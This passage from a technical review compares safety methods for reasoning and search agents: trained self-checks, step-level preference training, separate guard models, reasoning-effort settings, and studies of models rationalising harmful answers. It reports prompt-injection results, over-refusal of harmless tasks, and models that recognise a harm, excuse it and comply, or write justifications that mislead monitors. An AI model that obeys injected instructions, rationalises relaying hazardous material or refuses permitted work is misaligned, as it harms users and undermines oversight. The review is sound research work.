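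where $H_{\text{acted}}$ is the average harm among tasks it did not refuse, and $H_{\text{refused}}$ is any harm done before a refusal. Refusing more tasks can lower $H$ while the harm among the rest stays high. With the prompt, GPT-5's $H_{\text{acted}}$ went from 0.11 to 0.57. This does not mean that the model became more dangerous once it acted. Before, the average covered every harmful task, but afterwards it covered only the 9% that the model failed to refuse. Those tasks account for about 0.05 of the remaining 0.06, so nearly all the remaining harm comes from requests that the check let through.

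GPT-5's rise from no refusals to 91% also overstates the change. Without the structure, it had no refusal tool to call, but it probably declined many harmful tasks in words, since it scored only 0.11 on them, compared with 0.68 on harmless ones. The drop in harm from 0.11 to 0.06 is the fairer measure, though the structure also led it to refuse 24% of harmless tasks.

### Whether the check does the work

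After training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a safety block on 72% of AgentHarm turns, Phi-4 on 30.5% and Qwen3-4B-Thinking on 0.1%. Training still raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's completion of harmless tasks from 44% to 85% on Agent Security Bench, a test of injected instructions, mainly because the model stopped reasoning in circles. The safety block can't explain this gain because the model had almost stopped writing one, though it may have considered safety in its ordinary reasoning.

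Phi-4 learned to check selectively, spending an average of 81 tokens per turn on safety checks in harmful tasks and 11 in harmless ones. Qwen2.5-7B hardly distinguished between the two, spending 37 and 36 tokens. The researchers say in their summary that checks take up less than 20% of the output, but Phi-4's 81 tokens were 45% of its average turn on harmful tasks.

To isolate the effect of the check, the researchers trained another version of Qwen2.5-7B with the refusal tool but without the safety block.

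| Measure | With safety block | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Harm score | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Harmful tasks refused | 87% | 59% |
| Harm among tasks not refused | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Harmless tasks refused | 15% | 7% |
| Followed an instruction injected by the user's prompt | 42% | 49% |
| Followed an instruction injected by a tool result | 33% | 24% |

The block made the model refuse many more harmful tasks and lowered harm overall. The last row matters most for re-checks because the danger there arrives in a tool result, and in that row the model without the block did better. The researchers write that removing the checks raised attack success for both kinds of injection, but their figures show the opposite for tool results. This may be because the block mainly taught the model to judge the user's request. One comparison on one small model can't settle this, but it is a reason not to assume that a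 habit of checking extends to new material.

### What the tests leave unproven

These tests measure whether an agent carries out a harmful task, obeys a planted instruction or leaks private information. A model could do well on all of them and still repeat harmful material it retrieves, such as a poison recipe from a court archive.

The closest test is PrivacyLens, where an agent works on a legitimate task and must keep some of what it knows out of what it sends. MOSAIC reduced leaks from 32% to 26% of trajectories for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38% to 32% for Phi-4. Qwen2.5-7B also became slightly more helpful. Phi-4's helpfulness fell from 0.87 to 0.76, and its adjusted leakage rate fell only from 0.42 to 0.41, so much of its improvement may come from doing less. PrivacyLens also tests privacy norms, which differ from rules about dangerous detail.

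Nobody therefore knows whether a MOSAIC model would open a safety block after the third page of the poisoning example, or whether it would then leave out the details instead of refusing. The published checking rates don't separate a first turn from a turn that follows a tool result. The training environment also differed from web search in that it capped tool results at a length of 1,000, which is shorter than most web pages whether the cap is in tokens or characters. The ICML 2026 version of *Learning When to Act or Refuse* adds a larger reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, but keeps the same kinds of test.

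### Corrections trained on search results

Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, trained search agents on the steps where they act unsafely. They collected trajectories in which an agent answered a harmful request, then located the first risky step, the later risky steps and the final answer. At each of these points, they asked the original model to identify the danger and write a safer action. This produced pairs of safe and unsafe actions that share the same context, including everything retrieved so far.

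Training then uses direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward. For each pair it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{safe}} \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{unsafe}} \mid s)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the safe action becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one. Unlike MOSAIC's reward, this loss applies to a particular step, so training doesn't have to infer which part of a long trajectory was at fault.

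The table gives the harmful-compliance rate averaged over three sets of harmful requests. SafeSearch, Zhan and colleagues' method, rewards safe queries and answers.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.9% | 19.1% |
| Search agent | 52.1% | 27.3% |
| Search agent with unsafe queries blocked | 43.5% | 20.5% |
| Search agent with unsafe documents removed | 45.4% | 22.2% |
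| SafeSearch | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| COMPASS | 18.0% | 14.6% |

After COMPASS training, both agents complied with harmful requests less often than the same models without search. Training also raised their average accuracy on ordinary questions, from 28.4% to 35.3% for Qwen and from 30.1% to 34.1% for Llama. COMPASS used 2,000 harmful requests and 8,000 ordinary questions, about a ninth as much training data as SafeSearch. Its advantage over SafeSearch is small for Qwen and large for Llama.

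Part of the improvement probably comes from searching less. On one of the three sets, the average number of steps fell from 4.99 to 2.58, which suggests that the agent often stopped early. Stopping early is right for a harmful request, but it is weak evidence of how the agent treats a page it has read. Shen and colleagues offer better evidence that later steps matter. Like Zhan and colleagues, they saw harmful answers follow safe queries, and they also found that training only on the final answer worked less well than training on the steps too.

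This is the most direct evidence so far that a developer can train safer behaviour in a context full of search results. But COMPASS trains the next action, whether or not the model writes out a check first, and all its safety tests use harmful requests. After each search, the agent extracts the useful parts of the results instead of keeping whole documents, and this step would suit the poisoning example. A developer could pair an extract that keeps the investigation and the trial with one that also keeps the preparation details, and train the model to prefer the first. The details would then stay out of the context the model uses to write its answer.

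### A second model that judges each step

The model's own earlier judgments may bias its re-checks, whereas a separate guard can read the same history without having committed itself to anything.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) built such a guard, TS-Guard, from a 7-billion-parameter model. Before each tool call, it reads the request, the history and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe. In training, each wrong judgment removes a third of the full reward.

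Many guards stop the task when they detect a problem. Mou and colleagues instead return TS-Guard's analysis to the agent, which can reconsider and choose another action. They compared the two approaches using a GPT-4o agent on AgentHarm and on AgentDojo, which plants instructions in tool results during ordinary office and travel tasks.

| Protection | AgentDojo, planted instructions carried out | AgentDojo, user tasks completed | AgentHarm, harmful tasks refused |
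|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 26.9% | 62.5% |
| TS-Guard stops the task | 1.0% | 20.8% | 96.6% |
| TS-Guard returns feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% | 94.3% |

Giving the agent feedback was almost as safe as stopping it, and let it complete twice as many tasks. In a similar test with Qwen2.5-14B, the agent carried out 7% of planted instructions when it received the full analysis and 26% when it received only the safety rating. The feedback lengthened the agent's context by 36% with GPT-4o and 89% with Qwen2.5-14B, though the agents needed fewer steps. Mou and colleagues warn that an agent may ignore the feedback because they trained the guard and the agent separately.

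No study has compared self-checking with a guard on the same agent under the same conditions. On AgentHarm, GPT-4o refused 92% of harmful tasks with MOSAIC's prompt and 94% with TS-Guard's feedback. Against instructions planted in tool results in Agent Security Bench, MOSAIC's prompt reduced attack success from 67% to 27%, while TS-Guard reduced it from 80% to 6%. This suggests that a guard detects when outside text is steering the agent, which the agent itself often misses, but the comparison favors TS-Guard because Mou and colleagues trained it on examples from part of that benchmark.

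*StepGuard*, from August 2026, goes further in separating a dangerous context from a dangerous action. Its developers generate an unsafe trajectory, keep everything up to the risky step, and write two safe continuations, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. Because the safe and unsafe versions share the same history, the guard has to learn from the action itself. This fits the poisoning example well. However, the training labels both continuations safe, so it doesn't teach the guard to flag an agent that refuses a harmless task.

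The first version of this 4-billion-parameter guard flagged too many safe examples, classifying 91.1% of unsafe examples correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. Its developers therefore modified GRPO to give more weight to whichever class the guard was classifying less accurately. This brought accuracy to 86.4% on unsafe examples and 78.4% on safe ones, compared with 88.3% and 75.3% under ordinary GRPO.

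The next table shows how StepGuard and TS-Guard performed with the same agent, built on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AgentDyn is another test of planted instructions.

| Guard | AgentDojo, attacks / tasks completed | AgentDyn, attacks / tasks completed | AgentHarm, malicious score / harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% / 89.7% | 21.2% / 73.3% | 22.8 / 70.9% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% / 92.8% | 13.8% / 70.0% | 5.4 / 58.4% |
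| StepGuard | 1.2% / 90.7% | 9.3% / 66.7% | 3.4 / 52.8% |

StepGuard stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo without disrupting ordinary work. It was much more disruptive on AgentHarm, where harmless tasks closely resemble harmful ones. Each call took about 0.6 seconds, for a total of 2.5 seconds per AgentDojo task.

Both guards would miss the harmful answer in the poisoning example because they run only when the agent proposes a tool call. A good guard passes all three queries, and after the third page the agent answers without making another call, so the guard never checks the text that relays the details. A developer could fix this by making the agent submit its answer through a tool. The guard would also need training on hazardous information, which is not among the eight risk categories in the 10,815 examples that StepGuard's developers generated. Of those examples, 62.9% concern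 instructions planted in tool results. New categories may not need much data. Adding 1,000 examples of harmful intent raised the guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by 7.8 points on harmful requests and lowered it by only 0.2 points on planted instructions.

A guard that only blocks actions can't help an agent that is already too cautious. In *AGENTBOUNDARY*, Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured how common such overcaution is by matching permitted tasks that looked risky with forbidden tasks that looked routine. Both kinds used the same tools, and the agent often had to discover the relevant facts as it worked. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the routine-looking forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the risky-looking permitted tasks.

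They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model to rewrite the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent had learned so far. Its training examples include unsafe reasoning to redirect, needless refusals to reverse, and sound reasoning to leave alone. With this module, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks and still blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions. GPT-5.5's safety score over all tasks, including openly harmful ones, fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. Across ten models and agents, the module raised completion of permitted tasks by an average of 18.2 points and blocking of forbidden actions by 5.4 points. Without the training, the same module also raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 46.7% but reduced its blocking rate to 87.6%.

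The module learned when an agent may take an action, such as publishing something, not which details to relay. But Yang and colleagues trained it to avoid both unsafe actions and over-refusal, and a re-check on hazardous pages needs the same balance.

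## Setting how much reasoning the model does

After placing and training the safety checks, a developer still has to decide how much the model should reason during them. Many reasoning models have a reasoning effort setting, usually low, medium or high, which controls how much the model writes before it answers. Higher effort takes longer and costs more money. It makes answers safer in some studies and more dangerous in others, and the difference seems to depend partly on how obvious the harm is.

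### Aims that the model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful aims. In one version, the context stated the aim outright. In three others, the model could discover the aim only by combining separate pieces of information. Every version ended with a neutral instruction, and up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated book text surrounded the relevant parts. The table gives the average share of safe responses.

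| Surrounding text | Aim stated | Aim inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 52–60% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 40–46% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 40–45% |

These figures overstate how safe the responses were. A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for fully serving the harmful aim, counted as unsafe. A response that contained forbidden content but did not fully serve the aim could score 4 and count as safe, which is a weak standard for judging whether a model relays harmful material. The averages also combine very different results. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 75% to 82% of the inferred aims, and Gemini 3 Flash to 2% to 14%. All 15 models are now at least about a year old.

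The models could usually piece the information together. When Fu and colleagues substituted matched harmless aims, gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, reconstructed 95% to 100% of them, as did two other models. Confusion would have made the models look safer anyway, because a model that can't work out an aim is unlikely to serve it.

The comparison between stated and inferred aims is imperfect because the separate pieces also supply some of the information an answer needs, while the stated version contains only the request. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that models give far more harmful answers when the documents contain the answer, so the extra information may account for part of the gap. This doesn't affect comparisons between effort levels, which use the same inputs.

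Fu and colleagues made that comparison on the inferred aims with gpt-oss-120b, a larger model in the same family. The table shows its share of safe responses.

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

With no surrounding text, medium effort brought nearly all the gain in safety. In the long context, high effort added another 23 points, but more than a third of the responses were still unsafe. Averaged over context lengths, going from medium to high effort more than doubled the length of the reasoning. The aims that required the most inference generally had the lowest safety at low effort and gained the most from extra effort.

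To see what the extra reasoning did, the researchers classified the failures of gpt-oss-20b with 16,000 tokens of context.

| Effort | Average reasoning | Safe | Did not recognise the harm | Answered with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from the model recognising the harm more often. The share of responses that failed to recognise it fell by 51 percentage points as the reasoning became six times as long, and by another 9 when the length doubled again. Unsafe answers that included a warning fell more slowly, from 20.3% to 10.0% of all responses, so they rose from about a fifth of unsafe responses to more than two fifths. Longer reasoning seems to help the model notice a danger more than it helps the model act on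 it.

In the reasoning examples Fu and colleagues published, the model goes straight to planning its answer at low effort, but at higher effort it usually recalls its safety policy and considers whether it may answer at all. Recalling the policy may take more reasoning than low effort allows, though a few examples can't establish this. Fu and colleagues also warn that their analysis is observational and that effort may change other things, such as the style of the response.

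### Safety training and a direct instruction

The same study tested two safety-trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. One was trained on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 policy-reasoning examples. The other used SafePath, which trains the opening of the chain of thought to prevent harmful reasoning.

| Version | Safe, aim stated | Safe, aim inferred | Harmless requests refused |
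|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| SafePath | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |

Both methods eliminated the failures on stated aims. STAR-1's weaker result on inferred aims fits its training data, in which the danger was always in the instruction. SafePath did much better, but some of its advantage may come from refusing more readily. Both versions refused more than a third of the harmless requests in XSTest, and a model that cautious might well refuse the poisoning history outright.

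Fu and colleagues got better results with a system prompt telling the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before responding. On inferred aims, average safety rose from 68% to 97% for gpt-oss-20b, from 20% to 76% for GPT-4.1, and from 78% to 99% for GPT-5.2. Refusals of harmless but sensitive queries rose from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2, but fell slightly for GPT-4.1.

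GPT-4.1 does not reason before answering, so the instruction can help even without a chain of thought. It also seems to have helped gpt-oss-20b more than high effort did. With 64,000 tokens of text, the condition where that model had done worst, the instruction raised its safety from 40% to 95%. Telling the model what to think about may therefore be a first step that takes less compute than making it think longer. The benefit may be smaller in a search agent, since Yu and colleagues' own safety prompt recovered only a third to a half of the lost refusals.

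The distance between the pieces also mattered for one model. With medium effort and contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b was safe 86% of the time when the pieces were next to each other and 68% when they were spread through the text. For gpt-oss-20b, the difference was less than 2 percentage points. A search agent receives pages at different steps, often with long stretches of other text between them. A re-check that restates what each earlier page contributed would bring the pieces together, which might help models like gpt-oss-120b.

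### Harm that is plain from the start

Extra reasoning has a less consistent effect when the request itself is openly harmful. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 reasoning models on 1,128 harmful requests, without retrieval. Users can switch reasoning on or off in the Qwen3 models, so the paper could compare each model with and without it. With reasoning on, the mid-sized models refused more often, and their answers were less risky and harder to put into practice. But reasoning increased the risk in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, and in the largest, with 235 billion.

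Gao and colleagues attribute the result for the largest model to a tendency to help regardless of the request. With reasoning on, that model recognised harmful intent early in 71% of cases, compared with 93% for a 30-billion-parameter model in the same family. But the finding about very large models comes from this one model. Among the DeepSeek-R1 models, which they tested only with reasoning on, the largest was the safest, so differences in training may explain more than size does.

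Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* that reasoning damaged safety much more in three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. The first two result columns give the harmful-compliance rate, and the last gives accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Model | StrongREJECT, reasoning on → off | WildJailbreak, on → off | AIME accuracy, on → off |
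|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.9% → 3.1% | 79.6% → 24.8% | 50.0% → 19.3% |
| 8B | 32.3% → 3.6% | 71.1% → 27.0% | 40.0% → 14.0% |
| 14B | 53.7% → 0.5% | 66.8% → 14.5% | 56.7% → 21.1% |

They also tested limits on the length of the reasoning, from 1,024 tokens down to a handful. On StrongREJECT, harmful compliance fell almost steadily as the limit tightened. On WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harm, compliance stayed high until the limit allowed hardly any reasoning.

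Switching reasoning off is not a practical defence, because the models then lose much of their mathematical ability. The researchers instead trained them to make the safety decision before they start to reason. In the main test of the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful compliance on StrongREJECT to 5.4% and kept AIME accuracy at 46.0%, but refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 4.0% to 11.4%. Deciding this early suits plainly harmful requests, but the model can't take into account a page it hasn't yet retrieved.

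Longer reasoning may help little on plain requests because the models rarely change course. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes most current reasoning models as either staying safe throughout, like a rubber stamp, or turning harmful and not recovering. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) likewise concludes that reasoning models' safety decisions may involve far less deliberation than they appear to.

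### A possible reconciliation

These findings would be consistent if reasoning helps when the model has to work out that something is harmful, and helps less, or hurts, when the harm is obvious. This is an inference from separate studies that used different models, and none tested it directly.

The results for gpt-oss-120b support the first half, since more reasoning effort helped most where the model had the most to infer. When the context stated the aim, the model was already safe at least 98% of the time at its default effort, so extra reasoning could have helped only slightly. The results on StrongREJECT support the second half.

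Two results don't fit the simple version of the reconciliation. Reasoning made the mid-sized Qwen3 models safer even though the requests were openly harmful. But it made all three models that Chen and colleagues tested more compliant on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the harm. Recognizing disguised harm is a different task from combining scattered facts, but the simple version would still predict some benefit from reasoning.

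A second factor is probably what the model has learned to do when it reasons. The models that learned from DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly to solve the problem they are given, so more reasoning gives them more room to solve a harmful one. Wang, Tu and colleagues restored the safety of similar models with STAR-1 and left the reasoning on, so reasoning itself can't be the whole cause. More plausibly, extra reasoning helps a model handle hidden harm if it has also learned to consider safety while it reasons. The kind of comparison may also matter, because Fu and colleagues compared levels of reasoning effort, while the other two studies compared reasoning with no reasoning.

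The results of Chen and Gao are relevant to those of the four combinations of request and page in which the request is harmful, so the danger is visible before any search. Fu and colleagues' inferred aims are closest to the case of a harmless request whose pages are hazardous only in combination. But their test treats the inferred aim as the user's own, so refusing is always acceptable, whereas refusing an innocent user would be over-refusal.

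None of these results directly addresses the case where a harmless request leads to one hazardous page. In the poisoning example, the preparation details are plainly dangerous once the model has read them. If the reconciliation is right, reasoning at length about whether they are dangerous would add little. Reasoning would be more useful for working out what the page adds to the earlier ones and how much of the history the model can still write.

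### More effort also means more searching

In a search agent, the effort setting changes what the model reads as well as how long it thinks. *Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b averaged about 2 searches per question at low effort, 13 at medium and 26 at high, while accuracy rose from 15% to 33% to 36%. *DeepStress* (2026) describes a similar pattern in other GPT-based agents, which generally searched even more when the documents were poor. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), switching reasoning off doesn't reliably save money, because agents compensate with longer trajectories. These three studies measured performance and cost, not safety, and the safety studies above varied reasoning without live search.

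The combined effect on safety could go either way. Suppose that each search has the same small chance $p$ of returning a hazardous page, and that the model relays the dangerous part of such a page with probability $m$. Over $n$ searches, the expected number of pages relayed is

$$E = n\,p\,m$$

Going from 2 searches to 26 multiplies $n$ by 13, so $m$ would have to fall to a thirteenth of its old value to keep the risk the same. In Fu and colleagues' test, the same model's unsafe responses fell from 93% at low effort to 24% at high effort, about a quarter of the low-effort rate. The test didn't measure $m$, but if $m$ fell by the same proportion, the expected number of relayed pages would more than triple.

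A longer context could also offset the benefit of more reasoning. For example, gpt-oss-120b was safer at low effort with no surrounding text (72%) than at high effort with 64,000 tokens of it (63%). A developer can avoid some of this by limiting the number of searches separately from the amount of reasoning.

Longer reasoning can also lead a model to focus on irrelevant material. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simple counting questions with irrelevant mathematics mixed in, partly because retrieval systems often return documents that are only loosely relevant. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distracting passages, DeepSeek-R1 scored 70% when its reasoning was shortest and 30% when it was longest, while OpenAI's o3 was more stable. The study measured accuracy,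 not refusals. A search agent distracted in the same way could give too much weight to a hazardous page that is only marginally relevant, either by refusing because of it or by building the answer around it.

### Spending effort selectively

A fixed high setting therefore pays for long reasoning on pages that don't need it and may bring in more pages to check. Models can learn to vary the amount. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on harmful requests, harmless ones, and ambiguous ones that look dangerous but are not. The reward was

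$$R = r_{\text{fmt}} \times \begin{cases} r_{\text{safe}} & \text{if the request is harmful} \\ r_{\text{help}} & \text{if it is harmless or ambiguous} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the reasoning is correctly marked off from the answer and 0 otherwise. In early runs with only harmful requests, the model could earn the reward by refusing everything. Its responses became short, and it began to refuse harmless requests too. With the mixture, it learned to reason for longer on ambiguous requests, and it balanced safety against over-refusal better than models that learned from fixed examples of safety reasoning.

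That model judges single requests without retrieval, so it learns to adjust its effort to the request. A search agent would also have to adjust to each page, and individual pages may show few signs of risk. In Fu and colleagues' inferred aims, a separate judge found a safety-relevant cue in at least one piece in 53.7% of cases. In the remaining cases, a rule that increased effort only after a suspicious page would not have been triggered.

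A reasonable compromise is a brief check after each page, a longer one when a page contains specific dangerous detail, and one long check before the answer in every task. If a brief check took as much reasoning as gpt-oss-20b wrote at low effort, and a long check as much as it wrote at high effort, a task with 20 searches that turned up no such detail would need $20 \times 311 + 3{,}884 = 10{,}104$ characters of checking. A long check after each of the 20 searches would need 77,680. The brief checks would miss most dangerous combinations, so the final check has to compare all the pages, and its instructions should tell the model to consider what they reveal together.

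In the poisoning example, the model would check the summary and the newspaper account briefly, and the third page and the planned history at length.

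## How reasoning can justify passing on hazardous material

A longer chain of thought gives a model more room both to recognise that a page is dangerous and to find reasons for relaying it. A model rationalises when it argues for an unsafe answer instead of testing whether the answer is unsafe. Two studies from October 2025 measured rationalisation in models given harmful requests, but neither used retrieval. There is much less evidence about harmless requests that lead to hazardous pages.

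### Telling a check from an excuse

A safety check and a rationalisation can share most of their wording. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sentences of chains of thought under 16 labels, some of which differ only in how the sentence is used. A model is assessing intent when it considers why the user might want something, but rationalising intent once it settles on a harmless motive and treats that as grounds to help. Similarly, a remark that something is illegal acknowledges a risk if the model then refuses, but is only a show of caution if the model goes on to provide the harmful content.

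The second distinction depends on what comes next, so a person can make it in a finished trace, but a monitor checking the trace as it is generated may have to wait for later sentences. Automated labeling is also error-prone. With all 16 labels, the best general-purpose model reached an average F1 score of 0.56, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 0.64. Classifiers that use a model's activations scored 0.70 to 0.85 when separating harmful sentences from safe ones, and 0.25 to 0.50 with all 16 labels. All these methods judged each sentence separately, which must have lowered their scores on labels that depend on context.

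Kakkar and colleagues labelled 56,931 sentences from 1,018 traces in which open reasoning models at least partly complied with harmful requests. Intent assessment, in which the model speculates about the user's motives, made up 13.8% of the sentences. Intent rationalisation, in which it reaches a conclusion that excuses the request, made up 1.4%. A monitor that treated the two alike would therefore mostly flag speculation.

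A rationalisation can also be a truthful record of how the model reached its answer. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) describes models that learned goals and were later given written principles that conflicted with them. The models wrote plausible justifications for breaking the principles and played down the harm. Such a trace can mislead a monitor even if it leaves nothing out, because the model was looking for a justification as it reasoned.

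### Excuses that appear after training on mathematics and code

Models can pick up this habit from training unrelated to safety. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested nine open reasoning models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, including three s1 models, two that had learned from DeepSeek-R1, and models from Microsoft and Nvidia. Their developers had trained them on harmless problems, mostly in mathematics, science or code, using supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or both.

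The models received the harmful requests in StrongREJECT without any jailbreaks. The chat models they were built from gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, and the reasoning versions did so 60% to 95% of the time. This count is strict, since even a mostly unhelpful answer counts as harmful if it contains one real detail. GPT-5 then searched the chains of thought for sentences in which the model excused a request it had understood to be harmful. It found at least one such sentence in the chains of thought for 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. On 250 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 identified chains of thought that contained an excuse with a precision of 93.9% and a recall of 93.0%.

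The models could still recognize harmful requests, classifying 95% to 99% of them as unsafe when asked directly. At least one of the models, s1.1, did not copy its excuses from its training data, since its 1,000 training examples contained none of the usual phrases, such as "maybe the user".

Yong and Bach manually sorted 100 of these traces from five models into six kinds of excuse. The first three in the table were among the most common. The last two columns show how sentences of each kind changed two internal measures in s1.1-7B.

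| Excuse | What the model supposes | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless intent | The user has a legitimate purpose, such as testing a shop's security | +2.8 | −4.1 |
| Hypothetical situation | Nobody means to do it | +4.4 | −3.5 |
| Positive outcome | Some good could come of helping | +3.2 | −3.3 |
| Legal exception | The act may be lawful in some circumstances | +2.6 | −1.9 |
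| Education | The user wants to learn about the subject | +3.5 | −3.1 |
| Fiction | The user is writing a story | +2.9 | −3.0 |

To build the measures, the researchers used opposed instructions to make the underlying chat model comply with or refuse the same questions, and recorded its activations. The contrast gave a direction $v_l$ for compliance at each layer $l$. A second set of instructions, which made the model call requests safe or unsafe, gave a direction for perceived harm. The score at the end of a sentence is

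$$\frac{\langle h_l, v_l \rangle}{\lVert V \rVert}$$

where $h_l$ is the model's activation at that layer and $V$ joins the directions from all layers into one vector. The change is the score after a sentence minus the score before it, averaged over layers.

To test whether excuses lower perceived harm or the trace was already heading that way, the researchers stopped the model at an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse. Across 102 traces, the original excuses raised compliance by 3.1 and lowered perceived harm by 2.9, while the replacements changed them by −0.2 and +0.1. Everything before the sentence was identical, so the excuse itself caused the difference. When the researchers pushed the activations back towards perceived harm just after the excuse, the model refused more often. Without the push, about 90% of its answers outlined how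 to carry out the request.

This is good evidence that excuses matter, but they are only part of the explanation. Between 40% and 80% of the harmful answers came without an excuse. The compliance score of s1.1-7B was also already high at the end of the request, before the model had written any reasoning. Its training had apparently made it more willing to help, and the excuses added to that.

Yong and Bach remedied much of this with little data. They added 50 of STAR-1's policy-reasoning examples to the 1,000 on which s1.1-7B had been trained, and retrained the model from the start. Its harmful-compliance rate fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, with no loss on tests of mathematics and science. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved almost as much. A developer would still have to check for over-refusal, since the STAR-1 model that Fu and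 colleagues tested often refused harmless requests.

About 37% of the retrained model's safe responses still had an excuse in the chain of thought, followed by a refusal. The new examples had made the model less compliant, so an excuse was no longer enough to make it comply. An excuse in a trace is therefore a warning sign, but a monitor that treated it as proof of an unsafe answer would often be wrong.

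### Missing the harm, or seeing it and answering anyway

A reasoning model may answer a harmful prompt because it misses the danger or because it sees the danger and answers anyway. Fixing the first failure requires better recognition, while fixing the second requires recognition to have more influence on what the model does. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how common each failure is. They gave several reasoning models 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and divided each chain of thought into noticing a risk, analysing it, and deciding how to respond. One model judged whether the first stage identified the risk, and another judged whether the final answer was harmful.

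In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed, the model had identified the risk and then overridden its own judgment. For DeepSeek-R1 the figure was 93.7%. The researchers sorted these cases into three types, whose shares hardly varied across five models:

- In 57% to 59%, the model decided that a warning or disclaimer would make the answer acceptable.
- In 37% to 41%, it reinterpreted the request as harmless, for example as educational.
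- In 2% to 5%, it got tangled in contradictory conditions in the prompt and drew a faulty conclusion.

Other work also suggests that models usually recognise the harm even when they go on to give a harmful answer. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reasoning models with six ordinary chat models. Both groups detected harmful intent almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers. In one trace, a 3-billion-parameter model considers a request for a sexist email about a colleague, concludes that writing it would be unethical and illegal, and then writes it with no justification except that the user asked. Similarly, in Fu and colleagues' work, higher reasoning effort removed most failures to recognise harm but fewer of the failures in which the model gave a warning but still answered.

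Kakkar and colleagues seem to disagree. In 70% of their traces that reached harmful content, the five sentences before it contained neither caution nor an excuse. But both findings can be true, because a model that noted the risk at the start and then planned its answer for a page would count as overriding its judgment in the other study and as having no precursor in theirs. Together, the results suggest that models often drop the concern without arguing against it.

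Mao and colleagues also ran three Qwen3 models on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, both with and without reasoning. The table shows how often the answers were harmful.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 35.4% | 41.4% | 6.0 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 32.3% | 35.6% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.9% | 41.5% | 10.6 points |

Reasoning made all three worse, but the increases are small compared with the rates of harmful answers without it. They account for 9% to 26% of the harmful answers given with reasoning on, far below the share in which a model overrode its own judgment. These are net increases, so reasoning may have caused more harmful answers than that and prevented others. Even so, in many of the cases where a model overrode its judgment, it would probably have given the harmful answer even without reasoning.

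Gao and colleagues found the opposite for mid-sized Qwen3 models, which refused more often with reasoning on. The requests in that study were openly harmful, whereas WildJailbreak's prompts often include a story or a stated purpose. This may explain the difference, because a model that reasons about such a prompt can use the story or purpose as an excuse to comply.

### Repairing the step that fails

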